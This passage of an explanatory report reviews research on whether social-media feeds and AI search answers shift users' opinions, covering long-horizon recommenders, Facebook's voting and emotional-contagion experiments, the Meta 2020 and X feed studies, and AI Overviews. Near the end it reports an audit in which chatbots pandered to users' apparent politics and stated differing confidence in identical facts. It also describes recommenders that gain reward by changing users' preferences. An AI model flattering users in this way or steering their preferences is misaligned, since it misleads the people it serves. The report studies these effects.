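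*An Offer you Cannot Refuse* (Rystrøm, 2023) analysed Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. It measured how much rating activity lies between the point where a reader rates a category unusually highly and the point where the same reader rates it unusually low. This measure rose over the two decades, as one would expect if Amazon had made it harder for readers to change their tastes. But this is only indirect evidence. The analysis covers only 50,626 of about 15 million readers, and the data contain ratings, not recommendations. Changes in who rates books, or in what Amazon sells, could also have produced the trend.

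### Rewarding considered judgements

Penalties leave engagement as the main goal. In *Optimizing the news feed*, Christiano (2016) separated deciding what a feed should optimise from finding an algorithm that achieves it, and suggested machine learning for the second part. Such a feed could ask users for considered judgements of what they had seen, and learn to predict these instead of clicks. Someone who lingers over an infuriating post could then tell the system not to show more like it.

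Platforms have shown some interest in such signals. Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* describes a working group with representatives of seven platforms, which wrote in its paper that the signals have "much unrealized potential". But a considered judgement is still a label, like "unbiased" in the thought experiment, and a system that optimises over a long period can get better labels by changing the people who give them. Chatbots trained on user ratings have the same problem. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values Means Picking the Right Metrics* warns that optimising only for survey answers will probably fail in predictable ways, and recommends combining them with other research on users.

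### Reasons to doubt that feeds do this

The simplest objection is that many feeds don't plan ahead. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* describes the core of most recommender systems as a model that predicts which items will get the most engagement. X's feed works this way, scoring each post separately by adding up its predicted likes, replies and similar actions. According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), the best predictors are often ordinary ones, such as how often the user has engaged with similar posts and how often other users have engaged with this one. A formula built on such averages has no obvious way to predict that showing an unpopular post today will increase engagement next month.

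People may also be hard to steer. A single post competes with friends, work and the rest of the internet, so its effect on what someone clicks on a month later is probably tiny and would be hard to detect among the noise in training. It is much easier to gain clicks by showing people what they already like. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who notice that recommendations are changing them and deliberately ignore some to protect their original opinions. In the model, recommendations eventually stop directly affecting these users' opinions, but real people scrolling through a feed may not be so alert.

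Feeds may also be divisive simply because divisive posts get clicks straight away. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that many researchers blame a focus on users' immediate reactions rather than what they would say on reflection. In the two-step example, if the polarising post had started at 0.55 instead of 0.45, every system would have chosen it, however short its horizon. Users might end up just as polarised, but the system wouldn't be exploiting the change.

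I find these objections persuasive for feeds that really do predict one action at a time.

 They have less force against systems that operators train for longer-term results, and several of those are now in use.

### Long-horizon systems in production

*RecoMind* (2025) reports a live test on 40 million users of a video platform. It compared a system trained by reinforcement learning to do well over a whole session with one that always picked the best next video. The session-long system increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%. So planning ahead can increase viewing even within one session. The gain doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed, since the system may just have learned to vary the videos before people got bored.

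Gains over longer periods are much smaller. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system trained to build lasting relationships between users and the people whose videos they watch. In a test on 20% of users of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, it raised watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The paper says this gain reflects millions of additional active users, but 0.021% of even a billion people is 210,000. Results this small fit the view that people are hard to steer, though they don't rule out large effects on a few users.

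Pinterest has pursued long-term goals by changing what its systems predict. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test of a system that predicts whether people will come back to items they save. Each group had about 12 million users, and clicks on saved items during return visits rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a method that looks for behaviour within a session that predicts whether users will return later, and rewards recommendations that lead to that behaviour. Pinterest now uses this method in its home feed, related items, search and notifications.

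Neither method needs software that plans. A model that makes a single prediction can still have a long horizon if what it predicts lies in the future. In the two-step example, a model trained to predict total clicks over both steps would predict 1.25 for the polarising strategy and 1.00 for the moderate one, and so would select the polarising one. A system trained by reinforcement learning can also have a short horizon. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a shopping recommender trained by reinforcement learning on scores from another model, which its developers judged by item views in a test lasting about a week. An assessor therefore can't infer a system's horizon from the fact that a company uses reinforcement learning.

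*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment that provides the best evidence that a live system can prolong a change in its users. A platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what users did, and the recommender learned from their new behaviour and adjusted their feeds to match. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. This effect was unplanned, and it arose because the system kept learning from its users, without needing to optimise over a long horizon.

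A longer horizon can also be good for users. *Better Feeds* (2025), from an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, criticises platforms for pursuing clicks and likes over stronger signals of long-term user value, and recommends that they optimise for that value. This doesn't contradict the research on tampering, because the danger comes from combining a long horizon with a reward that is easier to earn from users who have been changed. Retention is ambiguous in this respect, because people return both to services that help them and to services they can't put down.

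### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose a feed shows more and more polarising posts. It may have learned to shift its users, it may be giving them what they click on at once, or retraining may be amplifying a change that began by chance. These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Does the system give up clicks now? | What happens with a shorter horizon? | What happens if retraining stops? |
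|---|---|---|---|
| It has learned to shift users | Yes, early on | Fewer polarising posts | Little change at first |
| Polarising posts get clicks at once | No | Little change | Little change |
| Retraining amplifies a chance shift | Only when it tries posts at random | Little change | The growth slows or stops |

The first column may be the easiest to check, because the operator's logs can record the predicted click rate of every post the system considered. A system optimized only for the next click will show the post with the highest predicted rate, apart from random trials and rules about variety or safety. If a system repeatedly shows certain users posts with lower predicted rates, and later gets more clicks from those users, tampering becomes a serious possibility. This pattern isn't proof, since the system might also choose those posts to learn about a user's tastes or avoid boring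 them.

The operator can then run the retraining test described earlier for frightening crime stories, this time with simulated users whose preferences can't change. This applies Kasirzadeh and Evans's second definition, though the result is only as reliable as the simulation.

Neither check shows whether real people have changed. To find out, the operator could randomly assign users to the long-horizon system or a one-step version for several months, then give both groups the same feed for a week. Any difference between the groups' clicks that week must come from the users, because the feeds no longer differ. Surveys of both groups would help show whether their opinions had changed or only their habits.

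### What to request from the operator

An assessor should start with the system's objective, including every predicted action, its weight and the dates on which the weights changed. The definition of each action matters as much as its weight. For example, a weight on "will return within seven days", unlike one on "will click", rewards the system for anything that brings people back, including a change in what they want.

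The planning horizon may be written down as a discount factor, the $\gamma$ of the two-step example. With a discount factor of 0.99 per video, the hundredth video from now still counts more than a third as much as the next one. If the operator says there is no discount factor, the assessor should ask for the longest delay between showing an item and recording the behaviour the system learns from.

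The third request is for information on how often the operator retrains the system, how much of the training data comes from users' responses to the system's own choices, and whether some users get a random or frozen feed for comparison. Without such a comparison group, even the operator may be unable to tell whether the system is adapting to its users or changing them.

Finally, the assessor should ask which metrics managers use to approve launches, how long the tests run, and which variants managers rejected. If managers launched every variant that raised time spent, and never stopped one because users regretted that time, the company is selecting for engagement measured over the full length of each test, even if its software predicts only the next click.

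## Testing what a live newsfeed does to its users

Training records show what a feed is rewarded for, but to learn how it affects people, researchers have to test it in use, often without the operator's help. They have four main methods, and the ones described later give better evidence of cause and effect.

### From test accounts to random assignment

The simplest method is to use an automated test account. A script watches or clicks on one kind of item and records what the system recommends next. Researchers can give two accounts histories that differ in one respect and see how the system reacts to that difference. But the script only imitates a person's clicks, and it has no opinions, so the test can't show whether the feed changes users' opinions.

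Researchers have used test accounts to investigate the disputed claim that YouTube leads ordinary viewers to extreme videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used "counterfactual bots", which start from a real viewer's history and follow the recommendations. Comparing the bot's path with the viewer's helps separate the recommender's influence from the viewer's own taste. Media Bias Detector's *Examining media coverage of misinformation* relays research in which viewers' own demand drove most viewing of extreme videos, and a later study in which only 0.4% of recommendations led to extremist channels. Even at that rate, someone who saw 200 recommendations in an evening would have about a 55% chance of being offered at least one such channel if those recommendations were spread evenly. They probably aren't, and viewers can ignore them.

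Studying opinions requires human participants. Liu and colleagues tested slanted YouTube recommendations on people and found that short exposure had limited effects on polarisation. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe the results of such experiments on simulated platforms as inconclusive and warn that they may not apply to real use.

Volunteers can also donate their data through a browser extension, as in Robertson's 2018 audit of Google. This data comes from real people using real feeds, but someone's feed may be full of angry politics because they clicked on angry politics, so donated data alone can't show whether the feed changed them.

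An extension can also alter the feed. It intercepts posts before they reach the screen and reorders, removes or adds some. Researchers choose at random whose feed it alters, so this method does show cause and effect, and it doesn't need the company's permission. However, the extensions work only in desktop browsers, while most people use social media on their phones. They also test the effects of the researchers' ranking rather than the operator's.

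The most direct method is to randomly assign some users to the operator's algorithm and others to an alternative. Researchers usually need the operator's cooperation for this, unless the platform lets users switch feeds themselves.

### Facebook's voting message

Facebook ran the best-known early experiments on its own users. On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, it put a message at the top of about 60 million people's feeds. The message encouraged them to vote, linked to information about polling places, and showed an "I Voted" button with pictures of up to six friends who had clicked it. About 611,000 other users saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.

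Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. People who saw the message with their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message. The margin of error was about a third of a point, so the true effect could have been close to zero or nearly twice as large. The message without faces had no detectable effect.

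Bond and colleagues estimate that the message brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their close friends, a total of about 0.14% of the voting-age population. In *Social influence and political mobilization* (2017), Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting.

The message was open about its aim. If Facebook had shown it only to likely supporters of one party, the message would have been just as honest, but nobody could have told from their own screen that Facebook had selected the recipients. Bond and colleagues point out that George Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes, so even a very small effect on turnout could decide an election if it helped only one side.

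### The emotional-contagion experiment

In January 2012 Facebook tested on 689,003 users whether friends' emotions spread through the feed. For one week it showed one group fewer posts containing positive words and another group fewer posts containing negative words. Each post with the targeted words had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out whenever a user loaded the feed. Control groups had a similar number of posts left out at random.

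Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) counted the emotional words in what these users then wrote. When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it hid negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. These effects were tiny, between 0.001 and 0.02 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individuals differ). The study also measured only what people wrote, which is an imperfect guide to how they felt.

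The experiment caused a dispute over consent. The paper argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts. Few users who accept a data policy would guess that it lets the company hide their friends' good news as an experiment. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that its ethics programme didn't cover the experiment because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. *PNAS* then published Verma (2014), *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, accepted that a private company had no obligation to follow the federal rules on human research, but was concerned that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

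### The Meta studies of the 2020 election

Facebook's parent company, Meta, later worked with outside academics on experiments around the 2020 US presidential election, this time with participants' consent. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the main experiment, which gave some users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports samples of 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

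The chronological feed greatly changed what people saw, and they spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, polarisation on issues, or affective polarisation, which is the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other one.

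Related experiments also found no effect on attitudes:

- Removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds cut political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. Opinions didn't move, but people knew less about the news.
- Another team reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that none of eight attitude measures changed.
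- *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes removing political advertisements for six weeks before the election, with no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation or turnout.

These results are evidence against the idea that small changes to a feed readily change people's politics. The researchers suggest several reasons for the results, including that three months may be too short and that it is hard to persuade people in the middle of a heated campaign. Participants' friends also still had algorithmic feeds, which could have influenced what those friends posted and shared.

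Meta could reject research designs only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academics had the final say over what they wrote. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as its observer, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

The later dispute concerns the comparison group. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ordinary algorithm during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues, who didn't report these changes, found that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources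 fell by about 24% around the time of the changes.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had 59. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic feed's figure by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them. The ordinary algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but 22% less instead of 41%. This is only an illustration, because the two teams measured untrustworthy content differently and over different dates.

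The dispute affects the results on attitudes less directly. Guess and colleagues compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had temporarily cleaned up, so nobody knows what a comparison with the usual algorithm would have found. Outsiders still don't know exactly when Meta made most of the changes or what each one did. Bagchi and colleagues note that platforms don't register changes to their algorithms the way researchers register experiments in advance. A company that knew it was being studied could improve its feed during the study.

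### Turning X's algorithm on and off

X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could therefore assign feeds at random without the company's help. In the summer of 2023 they recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and paid them to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey.

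About three-quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment, and the rest the chronological one. Half of each group was randomly assigned to keep their feed and the other half to switch. The experiment therefore tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off, whereas the Meta experiment had tested only turning it off.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
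|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Thinks the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on raised Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. It raised the view that the Trump investigations were unacceptable by 5.5 points and unfavourable views of Zelensky by 7.4. The margins of error are wide. The effect on priorities, for example, could be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points. An index of all the questions on policy and current events, which guards against picking out chance results, moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move someone from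 the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

The algorithm had no detectable effect on affective polarisation or on which party people supported. Most of the movement seems to have come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

Donated data helped to explain these results. Several hundred participants ran an extension that saved the first 100 posts under each setting, which allowed a comparison of the two feeds for the same person. News outlets accounted for 26.7% of posts in the chronological feeds and 11.3% in the algorithmic ones, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, and liberal ones only from 32.0% to 33.0%. Posts in the algorithmic feeds also had far more likes, averaging 13,212 compared with 2,781 in the chronological feeds.

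### Why turning it off changed little

People who left the algorithmic feed kept roughly the same opinions. Their priorities shifted by an estimated 0.9 points upward, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This part of the experiment had about three times as many participants as the other, so it would almost certainly have detected a change if switching off had undone the 4.7-point effect on priorities.

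Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry through the accounts people follow. Users who turned the algorithm on began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of activists. This would also change their chronological feeds, which consist of posts from followed accounts. The researchers estimate that conservative accounts' share of these feeds rose by 9 percentage points, or 60%. People who turned the algorithm off after years of use kept following the accounts it had helped them find. The change can therefore persist without any long-term planning by the algorithm.

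This would help explain Meta's null results. Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from long-time users and found that this didn't change their politics over three months. They had no comparable group turning it on for the first time. If Facebook's algorithm had already influenced which pages people followed and what they believed, the experiment could have missed that influence.

The opinions in the table fit this account. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm gave answers close to those of people who had used it all along. But those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. Reweighting the samples to remove such differences didn't change the results. Still, people who go out of their way to choose a chronological feed may also differ in personality, and could react differently to the same posts.

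Only 1,206 participants started on the chronological feed, so the main finding rests on about a quarter of the sample. Around 85% of participants said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed, and 89% of those whose settings the researchers could observe had done so. Correcting for noncompliance hardly changed the estimates. The participants were active users, so the effects are probably smaller for people who rarely open the app. X has also rebuilt its ranking software since 2023, so the experiment can't show which way the present feed leans.

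### Re-ranking hostile posts

Switching feeds in the X experiment changed the amount of news, entertainment and activism all at once. Re-ranking posts can isolate the effect of one kind of content. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in the feeds of 1,256 American users of X. According to the technology site The Decoder, participants' feelings towards the other party improved when they saw fewer such posts and worsened when they saw more.

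After ten days, the reduction in polarisation was about 2.1 degrees on a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 to 100. The Decoder reports that this is about as much as Americans' polarisation usually changes in three years. Polarisation was lower among people shown fewer hostile posts and higher among those shown more, which is good evidence that the posts caused the difference. Gauthier and colleagues found no such effect from switching the whole algorithm on, perhaps because that changed the amount of hostility less, or because other changes offset the effect.

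Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election, with 9,386 participants. Two ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. A third replaced some political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. The fourth added posts that challenged political stereotypes, and the fifth added stories from a range of reliable news outlets.

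Together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap on the feeling thermometer by about 1.5 degrees. Participants felt slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own. The effect is small, and only three of the ten main outcomes changed significantly. The rankings had no detectable effect on support for political violence or knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. The researchers couldn't alter feeds on phones, so they expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking everywhere.

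### Choosing what to compare a feed with

A chronological feed is the most common baseline, partly because it's easy to understand, but its drawbacks differ by platform. On Facebook it increased untrustworthy content and reduced uncivil content, so the algorithm looks helpful or harmful depending on which one researchers measure. On X it more than doubled the share of posts from news outlets. If people have used an algorithmic feed before, their chronological feed still includes accounts they found through the algorithm.

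Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment around the 2024 presidential election on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build feeds. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American users to a feed ranked by predicted engagement, a chronological feed, or a "diversified" feed that gave less space to toxic posts and to people who post constantly.

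Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. The feed didn't significantly change what users posted, liked or shared. The researchers wrote all three algorithms, so no company could change them during the experiment. But the researchers had to imitate commercial ranking, so the result applies to X or Facebook only as far as the imitation was accurate.

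The best baseline depends on the question. A chronological feed suits an assessor who wants to know what would happen if a user switched feeds on X tomorrow. To find out what years of algorithmic ranking have done, the assessor would do better to study newcomers, randomly assigning some of them to a chronological feed from their first day. A comparison with no platform at all answers a broader question. Gauthier and colleagues note that deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation, but deactivation removed friends' posts and everything else along with the algorithm. To find out whether an operator could have done better, the assessor should compare its feed with a feasible alternative, such as Brady's diversified feed.

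### Do people want what they click on?

Operators often defend engagement ranking by saying that it gives people what they want. Researchers can test this by comparing what people click on with what they say about it. Milli and colleagues audited Twitter and found that users felt angry or sad when they viewed the political tweets it recommended. That counts against treating every click as approval, but people can feel angry without wishing they hadn't read something, and news of a real injustice ought to make them angry.

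The rankings tested by Stray and colleagues reduced active use by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. Across the platforms, participants reported slightly worse experiences. The decline came mainly from the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes, perhaps because these replaced posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow. So a feed that reduces hostility between parties can still annoy its users, and people who spend more time on a platform don't necessarily like it more.

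On Bluesky, users of the diversified feed reported enjoying the platform more after the election than users of the engagement feed did. This is some evidence against the claim that people want whatever engages them most, but it comes from only one survey measure on a platform whose users lean left.

An operator could use considered judgements to check a ranking as well as to train it. It should ask users about both the posts the algorithm showed them and the posts it left out. Otherwise it will learn only which of the posts they saw users regret seeing.

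### What ranking teaches publishers

These experiments all measure effects on readers. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that they miss the effect on what people post. Ranking gives some messages a larger audience, which teaches people what to post and gradually changes what is available to read.

Suppose a newsfeed's algorithm shows angry headlines to twice as many people as calm ones, and a newspaper responds by raising the share of its headlines that are angry from 10% to 30%. Researchers then give half of a sample of readers a chronological feed. Both groups now see stories from the same angrier newspaper, so the experiment may find little difference between them, even though the algorithm has changed what both groups read.

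Randomly assigning more readers doesn't solve this problem. A newspaper won't rewrite its headlines because a few thousand of its readers are in an experiment. The Bluesky finding that users' own posting stayed the same doesn't settle the matter either, since the researchers changed what people saw, not the audience their posts could reach.

Stray and colleagues think the incentives for creators may matter even more than the direct effects on readers, and cite research that has observed creators adapting to algorithms. The effects on creators are harder to measure. A test could randomly assign some publishers, instead of readers, to a different ranking rule for several months and compare what they produce, but only an operator could do this at scale. Outsiders could check whether publishers changed their output soon after known changes to ranking weights, using publishers who depend little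 on the platform as a comparison. An election or a war in the same month could easily distort the result.

Clementson suggests that this can reconcile mixed findings on persuasion with serious concern about feeds. That is plausible, but it doesn't justify dismissing every null result. Anyone who claims that ranking has made the news angrier still has to show that the news has become angrier and that ranking is the cause.

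### Which of these findings show manipulation?

The emotional-contagion experiment is the clearest case of hidden influence in Susser and colleagues' sense. Staff altered the feed without users' knowledge to see whether their emotions would change. The effect was also among the smallest in these experiments, which is another reason not to judge manipulation by the size of the change.

The voting message did not hide its aim, so under the same definition it was ordinary encouragement. The version that offered only information had no detectable effect, and the friends' faces seem to have made the difference. If Facebook chose them because they worked, and didn't care whether the faces gave anyone a reason to vote, the message was manipulative under Klenk's definition, though not necessarily wrong.

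X's algorithm clearly influenced some users' opinions in 2023, but the experiment wasn't designed to show why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company. That weakens the natural suspicion that Musk, who endorsed Trump about a year after the experiment, had slanted the feed on purpose. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the shift in attitudes may be a by-product of ranking by engagement. If so, the case resembles the one-sided feed that nobody planned, which only some of the definitions count as manipulation.

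Under Marcia Baron's idea of recklessness, what X did after the experiment also matters. The company has had good reason to check its feed for a political slant since the experiment appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. To accuse it of recklessness, an assessor would need to test the current feed and find out what staff knew.

The null results from Meta weaken the sweeping claim that the feed was controlling people's politics from day to day, but they don't rule out that Facebook manipulated its users. A practice can be manipulative without changing the attitudes researchers measured, and removing an algorithm may not reveal the effects it had earlier.

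Rankings designed to reduce hostility deserve the same scrutiny. The participants in the study by Stray and colleagues had agreed to take part in research, but an operator that secretly used such a ranking to make all its users feel warmer towards their political opponents would be exerting hidden influence, much like the friends who shared articles about calories to keep someone sober. The operator could avoid this by telling users what the ranking was for. Some would probably object, and the operator would then have to decide whether to let them turn the ranking off.

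## Judging AI answers to questions of fact and opinion

Feeds and search results consist mostly of material that other people wrote, but an AI answer is a new text. The model picks the evidence, describes it and sets how confident the description sounds. Of the nine bus-lane studies discussed earlier, seven found shorter journeys. A model could write "studies generally find that bus lanes shorten journeys" or "research on bus lanes has produced mixed results". Both sentences are defensible and could cite the same pages, but they would leave readers with different beliefs. Neither includes the count, which readers could get from a list of the studies.

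A chatbot's answer can also change with the reader. *AI Pandering* (2026) describes an audit in which language models played users with different politics and talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Although the simulated users never stated their ideology, the chatbots moved towards the user's starting view in 60% to 90% of conversations and recommended different news sources to different users. They also expressed different levels of confidence in identical facts. This last result is the hardest to defend. A chatbot might reasonably choose different examples for a nurse and a farmer, but the evidence that a vaccine is safe doesn't depend on who is asking. Most users probably assume everyone gets the same facts. An operator that knowingly relied on this false assumption would be manipulating them under Susser and colleagues' test.

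### Fewer people reach the sources

Readers could correct a slanted answer by opening the pages it draws on, but AI answers make them less likely to open any. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested this on 1,065 Americans who installed a Chrome extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The extension sent the rest to AI Mode, but many dropped out or installed other software to get around the redirect, so Agarwal and Sen treat that group's results as exploratory.

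| Clicks to outside websites per search | Overview shown | Overview removed |
|---|---|---|
| All searches that triggered an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Searches that triggered no Overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The bottom row is a check on the method, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. The two groups clicked about equally often there. The figures come from an April draft. In a later article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8% and the rise in searches without a click at 34.5%. Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches, so their effect across all searches was smaller. By the draft's figures, websites lost about 15% of their clicks.

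Removing the Overviews did not measurably change how people rated their searches, and over 95% of participants either noticed no change or weren't sure. The links inside Overviews replaced few of the lost visits, since they produced only about 8% of all clicks. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), an observational study of browsing records, found that just 1% of visits to a page with an Overview led to a click on a cited source.

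Someone who wants the height of a mountain loses nothing by reading only the summary. But on a disputed question, the summary's accuracy matters more when hardly anyone checks it. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 Overviews and used a language model to compare 98,020 claims in them with the pages cited. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims and contradicted 2.7%. For another 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other, and for 7.0%, the text the researchers could retrieve didn't address the claim. An unsupported claim may still be true. But an Overview contained about 13 claims on average, so if the unsupported claims were distributed at random, more than three-quarters of Overviews would contain at least one.

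The websites cited in Google's AI Overviews were more credible on average than the first-page search results, scoring 0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, but more credible sources didn't reliably lead to better-supported claims. Of the cited domains, 29.8% didn't appear in the first-page results, so an auditor who finds Google's ranking fair still has to examine its Overviews separately.

### Can a short answer change someone's mind?

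Researchers studied this before language models wrote search answers. Google began placing short answer boxes above its results in 2014. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments on answer boxes and voice assistants with 1,736 Americans, using the same Australian candidates as the 2015 search experiments. In the first experiment, 421 people saw biased search results, either with or without an answer box that shared the bias. Across the first two experiments, answer boxes shifted voting preferences by up to 38.6%, and they could also reduce clicks and search time. In the third, a single answer from a simulated Alexa shifted preferences by more than 40%, and several answers with the same bias shifted them by more than 65%.

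Epstein's group usually reports such shifts as vote manipulation power, so the share of people who switched was probably about half as large. Participants in the first experiment rated their familiarity with the two candidates at about 2 out of 10. The percentages are therefore best read as estimates of how much a biased answer can sway people who know very little about the candidates.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) measured smaller effects on more familiar topics. The 2,004 participants saw mock results pages on four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary stressing benefits, some had one stressing harms, and the control pages had none. The summary appeared at the top or in the middle of the page.

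| Difference from no summary, in standard deviations | Benefits stressed | Harms stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intended behaviour | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for related policies | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The difference between the two kinds of summary wasn't itself significant, so the table doesn't show that warnings persuade better than good news. Placing the summary at the top strengthened its effect on attitudes, though this was clear only for summaries that stressed harms. Placement made no reliable difference to intentions or policy support.

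In both experiments, the researchers deliberately biased the answers. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues examined whether AI summaries influence opinions even when nobody intends them to. Their 1,912 participants read about two American events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 for courses on minority history. Some read Wikipedia's summaries. Others read accurate summaries that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written with no political instruction, with a liberal framing or with a conservative framing. Participants then answered questions about strikes and school curricula on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

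Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of the default AI summaries 3.57, with higher scores being more liberal. The difference was 0.14 standard deviations. Summaries with a liberal framing produced an average of 3.67, and those with a conservative framing 3.36. The default result is fragile, because the researchers found no significant effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. The most likely explanation is that the effect was too small to detect in these smaller groups. GPT-4o's default summaries led to more liberal answers than Wikipedia did, but the experiment doesn't establish whether one or both were slanted.

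Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that the team deliberately chose little-known events and would probably have found no effect with the September 11 attacks. Small effects could become important if they add up over hundreds of questions, but nobody has yet measured whether they do.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (August 2026) tests the effects of biased information and flattery separately. Participants learned about ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference, from answers that favoured or opposed the system in a neutral or highly flattering tone. Biased information had a strong effect on attitudes, and flattery had a smaller effect of its own. People who had already heard of ranked-choice voting resisted both. Prior trust in AI made people less susceptible to the biased information,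 whereas Xu, Dash and colleagues had found that trust made some summaries more persuasive. The reason for this difference is unclear, but "trust in AI" may mean well-founded confidence in one survey and deference to machines in another.

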